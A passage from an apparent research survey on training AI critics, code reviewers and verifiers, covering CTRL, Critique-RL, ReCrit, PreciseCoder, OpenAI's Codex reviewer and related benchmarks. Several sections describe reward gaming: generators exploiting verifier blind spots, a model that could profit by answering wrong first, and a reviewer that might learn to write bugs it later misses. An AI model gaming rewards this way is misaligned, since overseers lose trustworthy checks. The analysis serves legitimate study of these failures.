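| Critic | Passing after revision | Fixed | Broken |
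|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| After stage 1 | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| After stage 2 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| After stage 2, five rounds of revision | 16.2% | 9.2% | 0.9% |

Only 7.9% of the solutions were correct to begin with, and the critic from stage 1 led the generator to break more than a third of those. After stage 2, the generator broke about one in nine. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement between the stages came from breaking fewer correct solutions, and the rest from fixing more wrong ones. The trained critic gets no test results when in use, but it did as well as the untrained model did when given them.

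CTRL's critiques also helped a stronger generator, GPT-4o, raising its pass rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%. GPT-4o's critiques of its own code raised it only to 21.0%. The advantage didn't carry over to LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, where GPT-4o passed 33.4% with CTRL's critiques and 35.4% with those of the untrained Qwen model.

### Better corrections, poor verdicts

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of reward leaves a critic poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen critic on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for a correct revision, it became too cautious. The generator changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but hardly got better at fixing wrong ones. Subtracting a point if the first answer was already right had the same effect, which is unsurprising because a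 critique can't change the first answer.

The team then tried a reward of 1 for a corrected answer and only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right. This critic was too aggressive. It got more wrong answers fixed, but the generator kept changing right ones to wrong ones. Under each of the three rewards, the critic became better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

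Rewarding a critic for correct revisions can lead it to approve everything or to object to everything. Suppose, for illustration, that 66% of answers are right and the critic can't tell which. When it objects, the generator fixes 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 15% of the right ones. Objecting to everything then fixes 6.8% of all answers and spoils 9.9%, so the critic does better by approving everything. But if each fixed answer earns 1 point and each spoiled answer carries a penalty of only 0.2, objecting to everything gains 6.8 points per 100 answers and loses about 2, so the critic does better by objecting to everything. The mix of right and wrong answers biases this critic much as it biases one rewarded for its verdicts, but here the generator's reaction to criticism matters too.

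Xi and colleagues therefore rewarded verdicts directly. In the first stage, the critic gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the answer key. In the second stage, it gets 1 for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, and is penalized for diverging far from the first-stage critic. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter models on MATH, the set of competition problems.

| Critic's training | Right after revision | Verdicts right |
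|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL's reward | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The small bonus for verdicts seems to account for most of the improvement, since the second stage alone came close to the full method. The second stage alone is also fairer to compare with CTRL's reward, because the full method trains for 500 steps in each stage. With 7-billion-parameter models, the full method reached 58.4% after revision, compared with 53.9% for CTRL's reward.

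CTRL's original experiments fit this pattern. The average of its F1 scores for passing and failing code rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in stage 1, when the critic learned from critiques based on test results. Stage 2, which rewarded corrections, raised the average only to 69.1.

### The attribution problem

A correct revision doesn't prove that the critique was correct. Xie and colleagues print a critique of a program that should count the substrings of a binary string that have at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counts each group separately and adds the totals, so it double-counts any substring that belongs to both. For the string 01 with k = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3.

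The critic correctly pointed out that the program mishandles the overlap. It also falsely claimed that the program doesn't consider every substring, and advised checking all substrings one by one. A generator that followed this advice would get the right count even without identifying the double counting. In training, such a critique would get full reward, and nothing would discourage the false claim. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward, by contrast, depended on whether the reported flaws existed.

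Checking every substring is also slower than the original method. Advice like this may be one reason 16.6% of the programs revised with CTRL's help on LiveCodeBench ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the originals. Xie and colleagues attribute the extra timeouts to more comprehensive solutions.

This method may reward a useless critique if a strong generator fixes its answer anyway, or give no reward to a correct critique if a weak generator fails to act on it. CTRL removes part of the problem by comparing several critiques of the same solution, because a strong generator raises the rewards of the whole group. But chance still has a large effect. Suppose a generator succeeds 50% of the time after a useless critique and 70% of the time after a correct one. The two critiques earn different rewards in half of all comparisons, and in 30% of those the useless one earns the higher reward.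 The correct critique still earns more over many examples, so this noise mainly slows learning.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured how much a generator improves without a useful critique. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's first drafts averaged 72.33 points on the writing tasks in WritingBench, and the model then revised them.

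| Feedback before the revision | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every answer | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different answer | 0.55 |
| A critique by gpt-oss-120b, without special training | 1.49 |
| A critique by the team's trained critic | 2.78 |

The generator gained 0.97 points just by trying again, about two-thirds of what it gained with gpt-oss-120b's critiques. A reward based only on the final score would credit the critique with the entire gain, including the part that came from retrying.

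Kim and colleagues also found that a better critique doesn't always produce a better revision. When they replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 32-billion-parameter one and kept the same 8-billion-parameter generator, a judge rated the critiques higher, but the generator followed them less closely. In one example, which they chose because it shows the effect clearly, the task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters and conflict. The smaller critic suggested adding a rival and expanding the mentor's role, and the generator largely did so. The larger critic proposed redesigning the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax and the ending together, and the generator adopted only scattered pieces. On average, the larger critic still produced slightly better revisions, by 0.09 on a ten-point scale.

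### Credit for criticism that the generator used

Kim and colleagues' reward, TAISCORE, is meant to give a critique credit only if it names a real weakness, the generator acts on it, and that aspect of the answer improves. A judge, gpt-oss-120b, reads the task, the first draft, the critique and the revision together. It rates four things:

- whether the critique is accurate, specific, important and actionable
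- whether the revision follows it
- whether the revision improves the aspect that the critique addressed
- whether the critique and the revision stay faithful to the task

The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which serves as the reward. Its instructions call for a low score if the revision improved for reasons unrelated to the critique. No formula enforces this, so the reward's accuracy depends on how well the judge identifies what caused the improvement.

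A critic trained on the TAISCORE reward raised the generator's score by 2.78 points. The gain was 2.11 for a critic rewarded only for better revisions and 1.90 for one rewarded only for the quality of its critiques. The gap narrowed when the team used the critics to train the generator to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts. The generator then scored 75.96 with the TAISCORE critic and 75.63 with the critic rewarded only for better revisions. Alternating between training the critic and the generator for three rounds raised the score to 76.72.

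Readers' preferences agreed with some of these results. On 50 writing tasks, a majority of three readers preferred the generator trained with the TAISCORE critic 35 times and the one trained with gpt-oss-120b's critiques 7 times. The readers did not compare the TAISCORE-trained generator with the one whose critic was rewarded only for better revisions, which would have tested the new reward more directly.

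The reward can deny credit to a useless critique that happens to precede a good revision. It handles the opposite attribution problem less well, because a correct critique still scores poorly if the generator can't carry it out. The critic therefore learns to suggest changes the generator can make. This is deliberate, and it seems to work, since a critic trained for the 8-billion-parameter generator helped that generator more than critics trained for two smaller ones did. The critic might be less useful to a human reader, because it gets little reward for mentioning a serious weakness that its generator can't repair.

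These experiments also don't show whether the critic can refrain from criticizing good work. The team did not measure false alarms, and the critic can nearly always find something to suggest because almost any story or research report could be improved.

### ReCrit's four cases

A generator also has to learn when to keep its answer despite criticism. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains the generator instead of the critic. The model answers a science question, receives a comment and answers again. The comments come from templates that challenge the answer, endorse it or ask for a check, such as "Can you verify your reasoning?" The program picks the type of comment at random, so the comment doesn't indicate whether the answer is right.

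The reward depends on both answers. The table applies it to two imaginary models, one that revises freely and one that is cautious. Each starts with six right answers out of ten.

| First answer → second answer | Reward | Free reviser | Cautious reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| Right → right | +0.6 | 3 | 6 |
| Right → wrong | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | −0.1 | 2 | 3 |
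| **Total reward** | | **0.6** | **4.3** |
| **Right answers at the end** | | **5** | **7** |

The free reviser fixes twice as many answers as the cautious model but breaks three, and its reward is much lower. A reward for final answers would also favour the cautious model, by 7 to 5, but it would give equal weight to breaking an answer and fixing one. Under ReCrit, keeping a right answer instead of breaking it adds 1.6 to the reward, while fixing a wrong answer instead of leaving it adds 1.1. Revising therefore raises the model's reward only if it fixes more than about one and a half times as many answers as it breaks. The reward that made Xi and colleagues' critic too aggressive gave more weight to fixes, adding 1 for a fixed answer and subtracting 0.2 for a broken one.

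ReCrit gives a reward of 1 when the model corrects a wrong answer but only 0.6 when its answer was right all along, so the model could earn more by starting with a mistake. The Critic-Discernment Game instead gave a bonus for being right from the start. Xu and colleagues directed ReCrit's training mainly at the second answer, and there is no sign that the model exploited the difference in reward. First-answer accuracy fell by 1.3 points in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and rose by 1.3 points in a 9-billion-parameter one.

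On three multiple-choice tests in chemistry, biology and earth science, the smaller model's average accuracy after the comment rose from 38.2% to 51.5%, and the larger model's rose from 45.4% to 55.6%. However, both models changed more right answers to wrong ones than before training. The share of questions where this happened rose from 1.4% to 5.5% in the smaller model, despite the penalty. The team also tested the larger model by adding one component at a time, and the results help explain why.

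| Training, each row adding to the last | Fixed | Broken | Right after the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Reward based on the four cases | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
| Weights tuned for each case | 7.3% | 2.2% | 51.2% |
| More weight on the second answer | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| Separate model that picks the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

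Reinforcement learning reduced the share of broken answers from 2.7% to 1.7%. The increase came from the last component, a second model that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses one. The accuracy of 53.0% therefore measures the reward's effect better than the headline figure of 55.6%.

The jump from 45.0% to 50.1% is harder to interpret. If the four cases initially had weights of equal size, the reward would have ranked outcomes the same way a final-answer reward does, and something else in the training must explain the gain. But the weights do matter, since the model fixed more answers with a penalty of 0.1 for leaving a wrong answer wrong than with no penalty. With a penalty of 0.4, it fixed far fewer and broke more correct ones.

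Since the comments never pointed out an actual error, ReCrit mainly taught the model to recheck its own work. A model trained this way might still accept a detailed but false critique.

### Precise edits and correct code

In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) studied the unnecessary changes that models make when debugging Python programs. A debugging model doesn't have to write a critique, but changing a line implies that the line was wrong. Changing a program that was already correct is therefore a kind of false alarm. False alarms are also a major concern with deployed code reviewers such as OpenAI's.

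The team trained Qwen models on 5,274 programs with planted single-line bugs. One version earned a reward only when its repaired program passed the tests. The other, PreciseCoder, also earned a reward for precise edits. The team then gave the models 1,512 correct programs with a prompt that wrongly described them as buggy. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| | Before training | Tests only | PreciseCoder |
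|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs repaired | 36.5% | 55.1% | 55.3% |
| Edit precision | 35.8% | 30.0% | 64.9% |
| Lines edited per buggy program | 15.3 | 13.8 | 3.0 |
| Correct programs left alone | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |

Rewarding the model only for passing tests made it better at repairing programs but more likely to change code that was already correct. Every training program had a bug, so returning the code unchanged always failed, while rewriting extra lines carried no penalty as long as the tests passed. PreciseCoder repaired just as many programs and left far more correct ones unchanged, although its training included no correct programs. It still changed more than half of the correct programs.

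PreciseCoder's reward is

2/3 × tests passed + 1/3 × F1

where F1 is the harmonic mean of the precision and recall of the edits. To calculate these, the program starts from a known correct repair and replaces the part that fixes one bug with the model's edit. If the result still passes the tests, the model has fixed that bug. Recall is the share of bugs fixed, and precision is the share of edited lines that were needed to fix them. A repair that passes all the tests automatically gets a recall of 1.

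Suppose a program has one faulty line. A model that changes only that line earns 1. A model that also rewrites four sound lines has a precision of 1/5, so its F1 is 0.33 and its reward is 0.78. Both programs pass the tests and would earn the same under the simpler reward. (In training, the team rescales the two parts separately before combining them.)

Precision on buggy code carries over to restraint on correct code, perhaps because a program with one faulty line also contains many sound ones, and PreciseCoder loses reward whenever it changes them unnecessarily. It therefore practices leaving sound lines alone, which is the right decision for every line of a correct program. Training on correct programs also improved precision on buggy ones. When the team added 1,055 correct programs to the tests-only training and rewarded the model for leaving them unchanged, its precision on buggy programs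 rose from 30.0% to 53.9%. That model left 73.7% of correct programs alone but repaired only 50.6% of the buggy ones.

PreciseCoder may leave correct programs alone simply because training made it less likely to edit anything. In the team's tests, an earlier method that penalises large edits without checking whether they were needed left 43.3% of correct programs alone. PreciseCoder left 48.0% alone, but that figure is an average over three runs that varied by about six points, so a general tendency to make small edits could account for most of it. Checking the edits had a clearer benefit on buggy code, where PreciseCoder's precision was about six points higher than the earlier method's.

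The model's written reasoning also suggests that it rarely judges a program to be correct. On the correct programs, PreciseCoder proposed more possible bugs than the tests-only model, and Zhan and colleagues conclude that it learned to keep testing possible bugs and to return the code unchanged if it confirmed none. But it used its whole reasoning allowance, about 16,000 tokens, on 68% of the programs. It returned 63% of those unchanged, compared with 15% of the programs on which it stopped sooner. In many cases, it may have run out of tokens before it settled on a bug.

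Much of PreciseCoder's advantage over the untrained model disappeared when the prompt asked the models to check first whether the code had a bug. With that prompt, the untrained model left 68.3% of correct programs unchanged and PreciseCoder left 71.9%. The tests-only model left only 51.4% unchanged, so it still often changed correct code even when the prompt allowed it to change nothing.

The larger models behaved similarly on real software projects. The team applied the correct fix to each project before asking a 27-billion-parameter model to resolve the same issue. The untrained model broke 11.0% of the projects, the tests-only model 13.1% and PreciseCoder 8.9%.

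## OpenAI's code reviewer and the cost of false alarms

A debugging model can break code by editing it unnecessarily. False alarms from a code reviewer waste programmers' time, and a programmer who has checked several may stop reading the reviewer's other complaints. OpenAI designed its reviewer with this problem in mind. It trained the reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming released in September 2025, and of the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Trębacz and colleagues described the work in December 2025.

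The reviewer reads a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes to a shared codebase, and comments on the problems it finds. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as the company's own.

### When a comment is worth posting

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision. They argue that people bypass a slow or noisy safeguard, however good it is technically. GitHub made a similar choice for its Copilot reviewer. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes the policy as "Silence is better than noise," and the reviewer posts nothing in 29% of its reviews.

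OpenAI's team wanted the reviewer to post the comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A correct comment prevents the harm that the bug would have done. The reader has to check every comment, right or wrong, and a wrong one does further damage, for example by prompting a needless change.

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the reviewer is right with probability p, a comment on a bug that would cost 60 minutes is worth

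60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) = 70p − 15

minutes, which is positive when p is above 21%. If the bug would cost only 10 minutes, the value is 20p − 15, so the reviewer should be more than 75% sure. A comment on a bug that would cost less than 5 minutes never pays, even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes longer than the bug would. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

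The same rule favours reporting weak suspicions of serious bugs. If a bug would take up ten hours, a comment is worth making at any confidence above 2.5%. The rule therefore doesn't justify a reviewer that rarely comments in general. It works only if the reviewer can estimate its own confidence and the severity of the bug. It also values each comment separately, although the tenth false alarm of the day may do more harm than the first.

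Developers can adjust the balance between precision and recall by changing the reviewer's instructions. The team tested instructions ranging from reporting only critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible, and precision fell as recall rose. CriticGPT's search over critique length allowed much the same trade-off.

The extra recall can take up a lot of developers' time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, on pull requests containing bugs that people had discovered only after accepting the change. When prompted for important findings, the model posted 3.6 comments per pull request and found 51.8% of these bugs. When prompted for comprehensive findings, it posted 5.4 comments and found 57.8%. That is about 30 more comments for each additional bug. If all the others were false, and each wasted 15 minutes, catching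 the additional bug would have to save more than seven hours to justify them. Some of the others were probably real problems that nobody had recorded, so the true figure is lower, and many bugs that reach users take up more time than that anyway.

The models in this study reduced the burden on readers by ranking their comments by severity. The first three comments contained 89% of the bugs the models found, so a busy reader could stop there.

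### What the reviewer needs to see

Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the *diff*, the lines that a pull request adds or removes, perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. OpenAI had experienced software engineers grade comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the diff, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also see the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI reports the two additions together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

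OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that the engineers found comments from GPT-5-Codex, which was trained specifically for code review, less likely than GPT-5's to be incorrect or unimportant. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the review training either, because GPT-5-Codex had also received more training in writing code.

The engineers' grades are uncertain. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said it is very hard to judge a comment on code you don't maintain, and that even on familiar code it had sometimes taken an hour to discover that a comment that looked wrong was right. So graders may have marked some correct comments as false alarms, and the estimate of five minutes for checking may be too low.

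*Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) illustrates why the repository matters with a hypothetical cleanup that renames an internal notification from "rawResponseItem/completed" to "rawResponseItem/done". The program still compiles, but another OpenAI product listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. The changed line doesn't show this, but a team can write such knowledge into a file of rules that the reviewer reads.

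In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer made 98% of the required findings when it had the rules, compared with 58.3% in the baseline. These July 2026 figures are the newest for the product, but they measure how well it applies existing rules. Srikanth, who warns that broad instructions "could easily create noise", also tested harmless changes but did not report how often the reviewer objected to them.

Missing context may also partly explain why reviewers in *Lights-off?* found far fewer bugs in two large company repositories than in open-source projects. In the company code, 22.8% of the bugs were visible from the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source code. This difference accounted for about a fifth of the drop in performance.

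Models with access to the repository can still miss bugs. Leading models opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in only about 8% of their turns. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition in Selenium, a tool for testing websites. The pull request's description and a comment in the code both stated what the condition was supposed to do, and the models treated those statements as accurate. Running the code might have exposed the mistake.

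### Comments that lead to changes

Within OpenAI, 52.7% of the reviewer's comments led the author to change the code. The rate was 46% on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% on those written by people. Users reacted positively to over 80% of the comments they rated.

These figures measure how useful the posted comments were, so they don't reflect the bugs that the reviewer missed. Suppose the code under review contains 100 bugs. Reviewer A posts ten comments, eight of which find a bug and lead to a change. Reviewer B posts 100, of which 50 do. A has the higher rate, 80% to 50%, but misses 92 bugs, while B misses 50.

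*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 pull requests, each of which had introduced a known bug. One system, Google's Gemini Code Assist, was much like A. AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Many useful comments suggested improvements unrelated to the bug. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs.

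The rate of code changes is also a rough measure of whether comments are correct, because an author may ignore a correct comment or change sound code to satisfy a mistaken one. Accepting a mistaken comment takes little effort when Codex makes the change, as it often does at OpenAI.

Trębacz and colleagues compare how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes in model-written and human-written code. They do this partly because the same underlying model writes and reviews code, so it could learn to write bugs that it misses as a reviewer. They conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code. However, this comparison would not reveal the missed bugs, because they would draw no comments. A fall in the number of comments might reveal the problem. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, but the team gives no matching figure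 for human-written ones.

Other evidence does bear on missed bugs:

- Datadog, a company that monitors other companies' software, went back to pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and had Codex review them. In OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026), engineers confirmed that its comments would have made a difference in more than ten cases, or about 22% of the incidents. People had already approved all of these changes, so this is a hard test. But the engineers knew what had gone wrong, which makes a relevant comment easier to recognise than it would have been at the time.
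- Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, turned human reviewers' complaints into automatic tests. They gave each AI reviewer's comments to a coding agent, which revised the program, and then ran the tests. Codex and three other reviewers together resolved only about 40% of the complaints. The method can undercount, because it also requires the right remedy. In one case, Claude Code noticed that a 200-character limit was too short but suggested a longer limit, whereas the human reviewer had wanted no limit. The test counted this as a failure.

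OpenAI's team also reports that fewer accepted pull requests later needed a bug fix. This is a better measure of the reviewer's value than reactions to its comments, but the coding models were improving over the same period, which could explain some of the drop. The team warns that developers may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee, and Trębacz said in the talk that some already relied on it to verify their code.

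### Less thinking, more missed bugs in model-written code

Reviewing a code change usually takes less computation than writing it, because the reviewer only has to find one problem. To see how little computation is enough, Trębacz and colleagues collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found in OpenAI's code and that people had confirmed. They then had GPT-5.1-Codex review the same code with different limits on its reasoning.

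The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even when it used only a small fraction of the computation spent writing the code. More reasoning mostly reduced false alarms and made its confidence more accurate. But recall was always lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people, and it fell faster on Codex's code as the reasoning budget shrank.

One possible reason is that a model tends to classify its own mistakes as correct, so it needs longer to detect them. The model-written code may also have contained harder bugs, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. In either case, a developer who sets the budget by testing on human-written code will set it too low for model-written code. The recall figures are probably too high for both kinds of code, because the test includes only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer found.

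In *Lights-off?*, raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, from its lowest to its highest setting increased the share of bugs it found from about 36% to 57%, but cost 23 times as much.

### Should a critic used in training object more?

OpenAI also uses automated checks as a reward when it trains models to write code. Trębacz and colleagues argue that these checks should be over-sensitive, while a reviewer that serves programmers should be cautious. No programmer has to read the false alarms during training. The checks can also use extra information about the task, which removes the need to guess what the developer intended.

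The team presents this as a design principle and reports no experiment to test it, but simple arithmetic supports it. The table compares two imaginary critics. In training, a program earns 1 if the critic approves it and 0 if the critic flags it, so the average gain from writing correct code instead of flawed code is the difference between the two rates. The last column shows what a human reader would experience if 10% of programs were flawed.

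| Critic | Flawed programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Reward gained by being correct | Precision for a reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-sensitive | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 25% |
| Cautious | 60% | 5% | 0.55 | 57% |

The over-sensitive critic gives the generator a slightly stronger incentive to write correct code, although three-quarters of the errors it reports are false alarms. A person would probably prefer the cautious critic.

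This argument assumes that the false alarms are random. As with CriticGPT, the generator could learn a bad habit from a mistake that the critic keeps repeating. Suppose half of the correct programs lack redundant checks on their inputs, and all the false alarms fall on that half. The over-sensitive critic then flags 60% of the correct programs without these checks and none of those with them. Adding redundant checks to a correct program raises its expected reward by 0.60, as much as the average gain from being correct. With the cautious critic, adding them raises the expected reward by only 0.10.

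Trębacz and colleagues warn of this risk, saying that a generator optimised too strongly for the reward may write "overly cautious or stylised outputs" that frustrate users. They give this as a reason not to use one verifier both to train the generator and to review outputs for users. But a separate reviewer for users doesn't remove the problem, because the generator still learns from the over-sensitive one.

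A cautious critic, however, approves 40% of the flawed programs in this example. If those programs have something in common, the generator can learn to write that kind of bug, much as a generator learned to exploit *ScalePRM*'s verifiers. This is worse than adding redundant checks, because readers can see and delete those, while a bug that the critic overlooks may stay hidden. An over-sensitive critic therefore seems preferable in training, provided that developers look for patterns in its false alarms and correct them. Rewarding the critic for avoiding unnecessary complaints, as PreciseCoder rewards precise edits, would also help.

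### Filtering out false alarms without losing bugs

Developers can let a reviewer report many suspected bugs and filter the reports before anyone reads them, instead of limiting what it reports. Filtering is harder than it looks because one failing run of a program is enough to confirm a bug, but the filter can safely dismiss a report only by ruling out every run that could trigger the error.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents EVIDENT, a filter for warnings from static analysers, programs that look for errors in code without running it. In one example from an Android driver, the code rejects any input above 16 and then uses the input to decide how far to write into a list with 16 places. This is unsafe despite the check, because the program later cuts the 64-bit input down to 32 bits. The negative number −(2³² − 17) passes the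 check and becomes 17, so the program writes past the end of the list. Both a human review and an earlier filter based on language models had overlooked this bug.

EVIDENT uses a language model to prepare the analysis but not to decide the result:

1. The model writes a small program, called a harness, that sets up the conditions under which the suspicious code runs.
2. Automatic checks look for mistakes in the harness that could hide the bug. For example, the harness must allow every value that a numerical input could take, so the model can't assume that the input lies between 0 and 16.
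3. Frama-C/Eva, a more precise static analyser, works out which values are possible at each point in the harness.
4. EVIDENT removes the warning only if the harness passes the checks and the analyser proves that the error can't occur there. Otherwise it keeps the warning.

Li and colleagues tested several filters, all using GPT-5.5, on 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 160 were false alarms and 40 were confirmed bugs. The Codex filters could search the whole source code, but they were general coding agents asked about each warning, not OpenAI's trained reviewer.

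| Filter | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs removed (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid removing real bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| BugLens, an earlier filter | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| EVIDENT's analysis, with the model deciding | 98 | 4 | 67.0% |

EVIDENT was less accurate than Codex, but it kept 18 more real bugs while leaving 22 more false alarms for people to check. If each false alarm takes 15 minutes to check and each real bug takes 5, that is seven hours of extra work, or about 23 minutes per additional bug. The extra work is well worth it when the bugs are serious, such as a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite a phone's memory.

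The analyser makes the decision because GPT-5.5 dismissed four real bugs when it saw the analyser's results and could overrule them (last row of the table). It dismissed three of the four because it was wrong about how C handles integers.

EVIDENT's score of zero out of 40 doesn't prove that it is safe, because a filter that loses 7% of real bugs would still keep all 40 about one time in twenty. The checks on the harness cover only the kinds of mistake the team anticipated. The method also needs a warning that identifies a precise error and traces how the data reaches it, which few code review comments do.

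Some suspected bugs are easier to settle by running the program. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used teams of AI agents to look for security flaws in widely used software and argue against one another's findings. In a campaign with more than 80 agents, ten dedicated reviewers unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, an encryption library, had a flaw that would let an attacker decrypt messages by sending altered copies and watching how the library reacted to each one.

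The flaw did not exist. An altered message with valid formatting produces a wrong key, and decryption fails just as it does when the formatting is invalid. The agents had assumed that such a message would reveal the real key and so cause a different reaction. A fresh copy of the model compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, and the two with wrong keys returned identical results. Agarwal then required a test, where possible, before reporting any security flaw.

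Tests can mislead too. In a later campaign, a test appeared to confirm that a library leaked secret data, but the test had detected its own calculation.

Agarwal's process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws, and at least one of the rejected flaws was real. The agents had unanimously dismissed an error in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. Another agent, told to look for ways to make the error exploitable, found that a 4.8-kilobyte file was enough. The flaw now has an official entry in the public list of security vulnerabilities. Agarwal did not measure how many other real flaws the process rejected.

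## How critics fare on unfamiliar errors

Developers train a critic on one collection of answers and then use it on others. The new answers can differ from the training data in four ways:

- The subject is new, for example financial reports instead of mathematics.
- The problems are harder.
- A stronger model, or just a different one, wrote the answers.
- The errors are natural, whereas those in training were inserted.

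Tests seldom change only one of these factors at a time. Many also use general models that were prompted rather than trained to look for errors. Such tests show how hard the errors are to find, but not whether training on familiar errors helps with unfamiliar ones.

### Harder problems

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested trained verifiers on much harder mathematics than most had seen. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. More than three-quarters of these solutions answer open-ended questions, compared with about a tenth in ProcessBench.

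Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, had led ProcessBench with a score of 78.3 for finding the first error, but it scored 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. The table compares two trained verifiers with general models that were only prompted.

| Model | Wrong steps caught | False alarms on steps | Flawed solutions rejected | False alarms on solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (trained) | 22.1% | 10.5% | 78.0% | 44.4% |
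| UniversalPRM-7B (trained) | 48.4% | 20.0% | 81.7% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 (prompted) | 78.7% | 5.6% | 93.7% | 14.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (prompted) | 61.7% | 5.5% | 79.7% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (prompted) | 43.7% | 2.5% | 58.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4.1 (prompted) | 14.1% | 1.8% | 20.3% | 2.4% |

The Qwen verifier looks strict on whole solutions but lenient on individual steps. It looks strict because a single flagged step is enough to reject a solution. If it wrongly flagged 10.5% of correct steps at random, it would reject 63% of correct nine-step solutions. It looks lenient because the annotators marked every step resting on an earlier mistake as wrong, which makes about five wrong steps per flawed solution. A verifier that flagged only the original mistake would catch about 20% of those steps. Pandit and colleagues explained this rule to the general models in the prompt, but a process reward model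 doesn't take such instructions.

The solution columns are therefore a fairer comparison for the trained verifiers, but GPT-5 still misses fewer flaws and raises fewer false alarms than either. The Qwen verifier identified the first error in only 28.0% of flawed solutions, so nearly two-thirds of its correct rejections were based on the wrong step. Its false alarm rate is a rough estimate, because the percentages suggest a sample of only 18 correct solutions.

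Pandit and colleagues point out that process reward models learn whether a step could lead to the right final answer, which is little help with a proof. But GPT-5 is also far better at math than the models these verifiers were built on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

The *LeanPRM* experiments isolate the effect of training because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model different kinds of reinforcement learning. Each of the first two columns shows the average of the model's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, where guessing scores 50. The last column shows its ProcessBench score.

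| Training | Hard2Verify | Olympiad attempts graded by people | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 53.8 | 74.3 |
| Solving problems | 33.6 | 52.4 | 71.2 |
| Finding errors, with PRM800K's human labels | 63.1 | 57.0 | 83.0 |
| Finding errors, with labels from Lean | 72.8 | 66.4 | 74.9 |

Each kind of error-finding practice helped most on work that resembled it. Training on PRM800K, which contains short solutions, added 8.7 points on ProcessBench but only 3.2 on the olympiad attempts. Training on proofs labelled by Lean added 0.6 points on ProcessBench and 12.6 on the olympiad attempts. The gains on Hard2Verify are partly due to format, because unreadable verdicts count as wrong. This is probably why the untrained model scored below chance.

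Practice at solving problems didn't help at all, although it raised the model's success on its own validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5%. Pandit and colleagues noticed that better solvers tend to be better verifiers and suggested that some solving ability is needed for verifying. These results are compatible with that suggestion, but solving ability evidently isn't enough.

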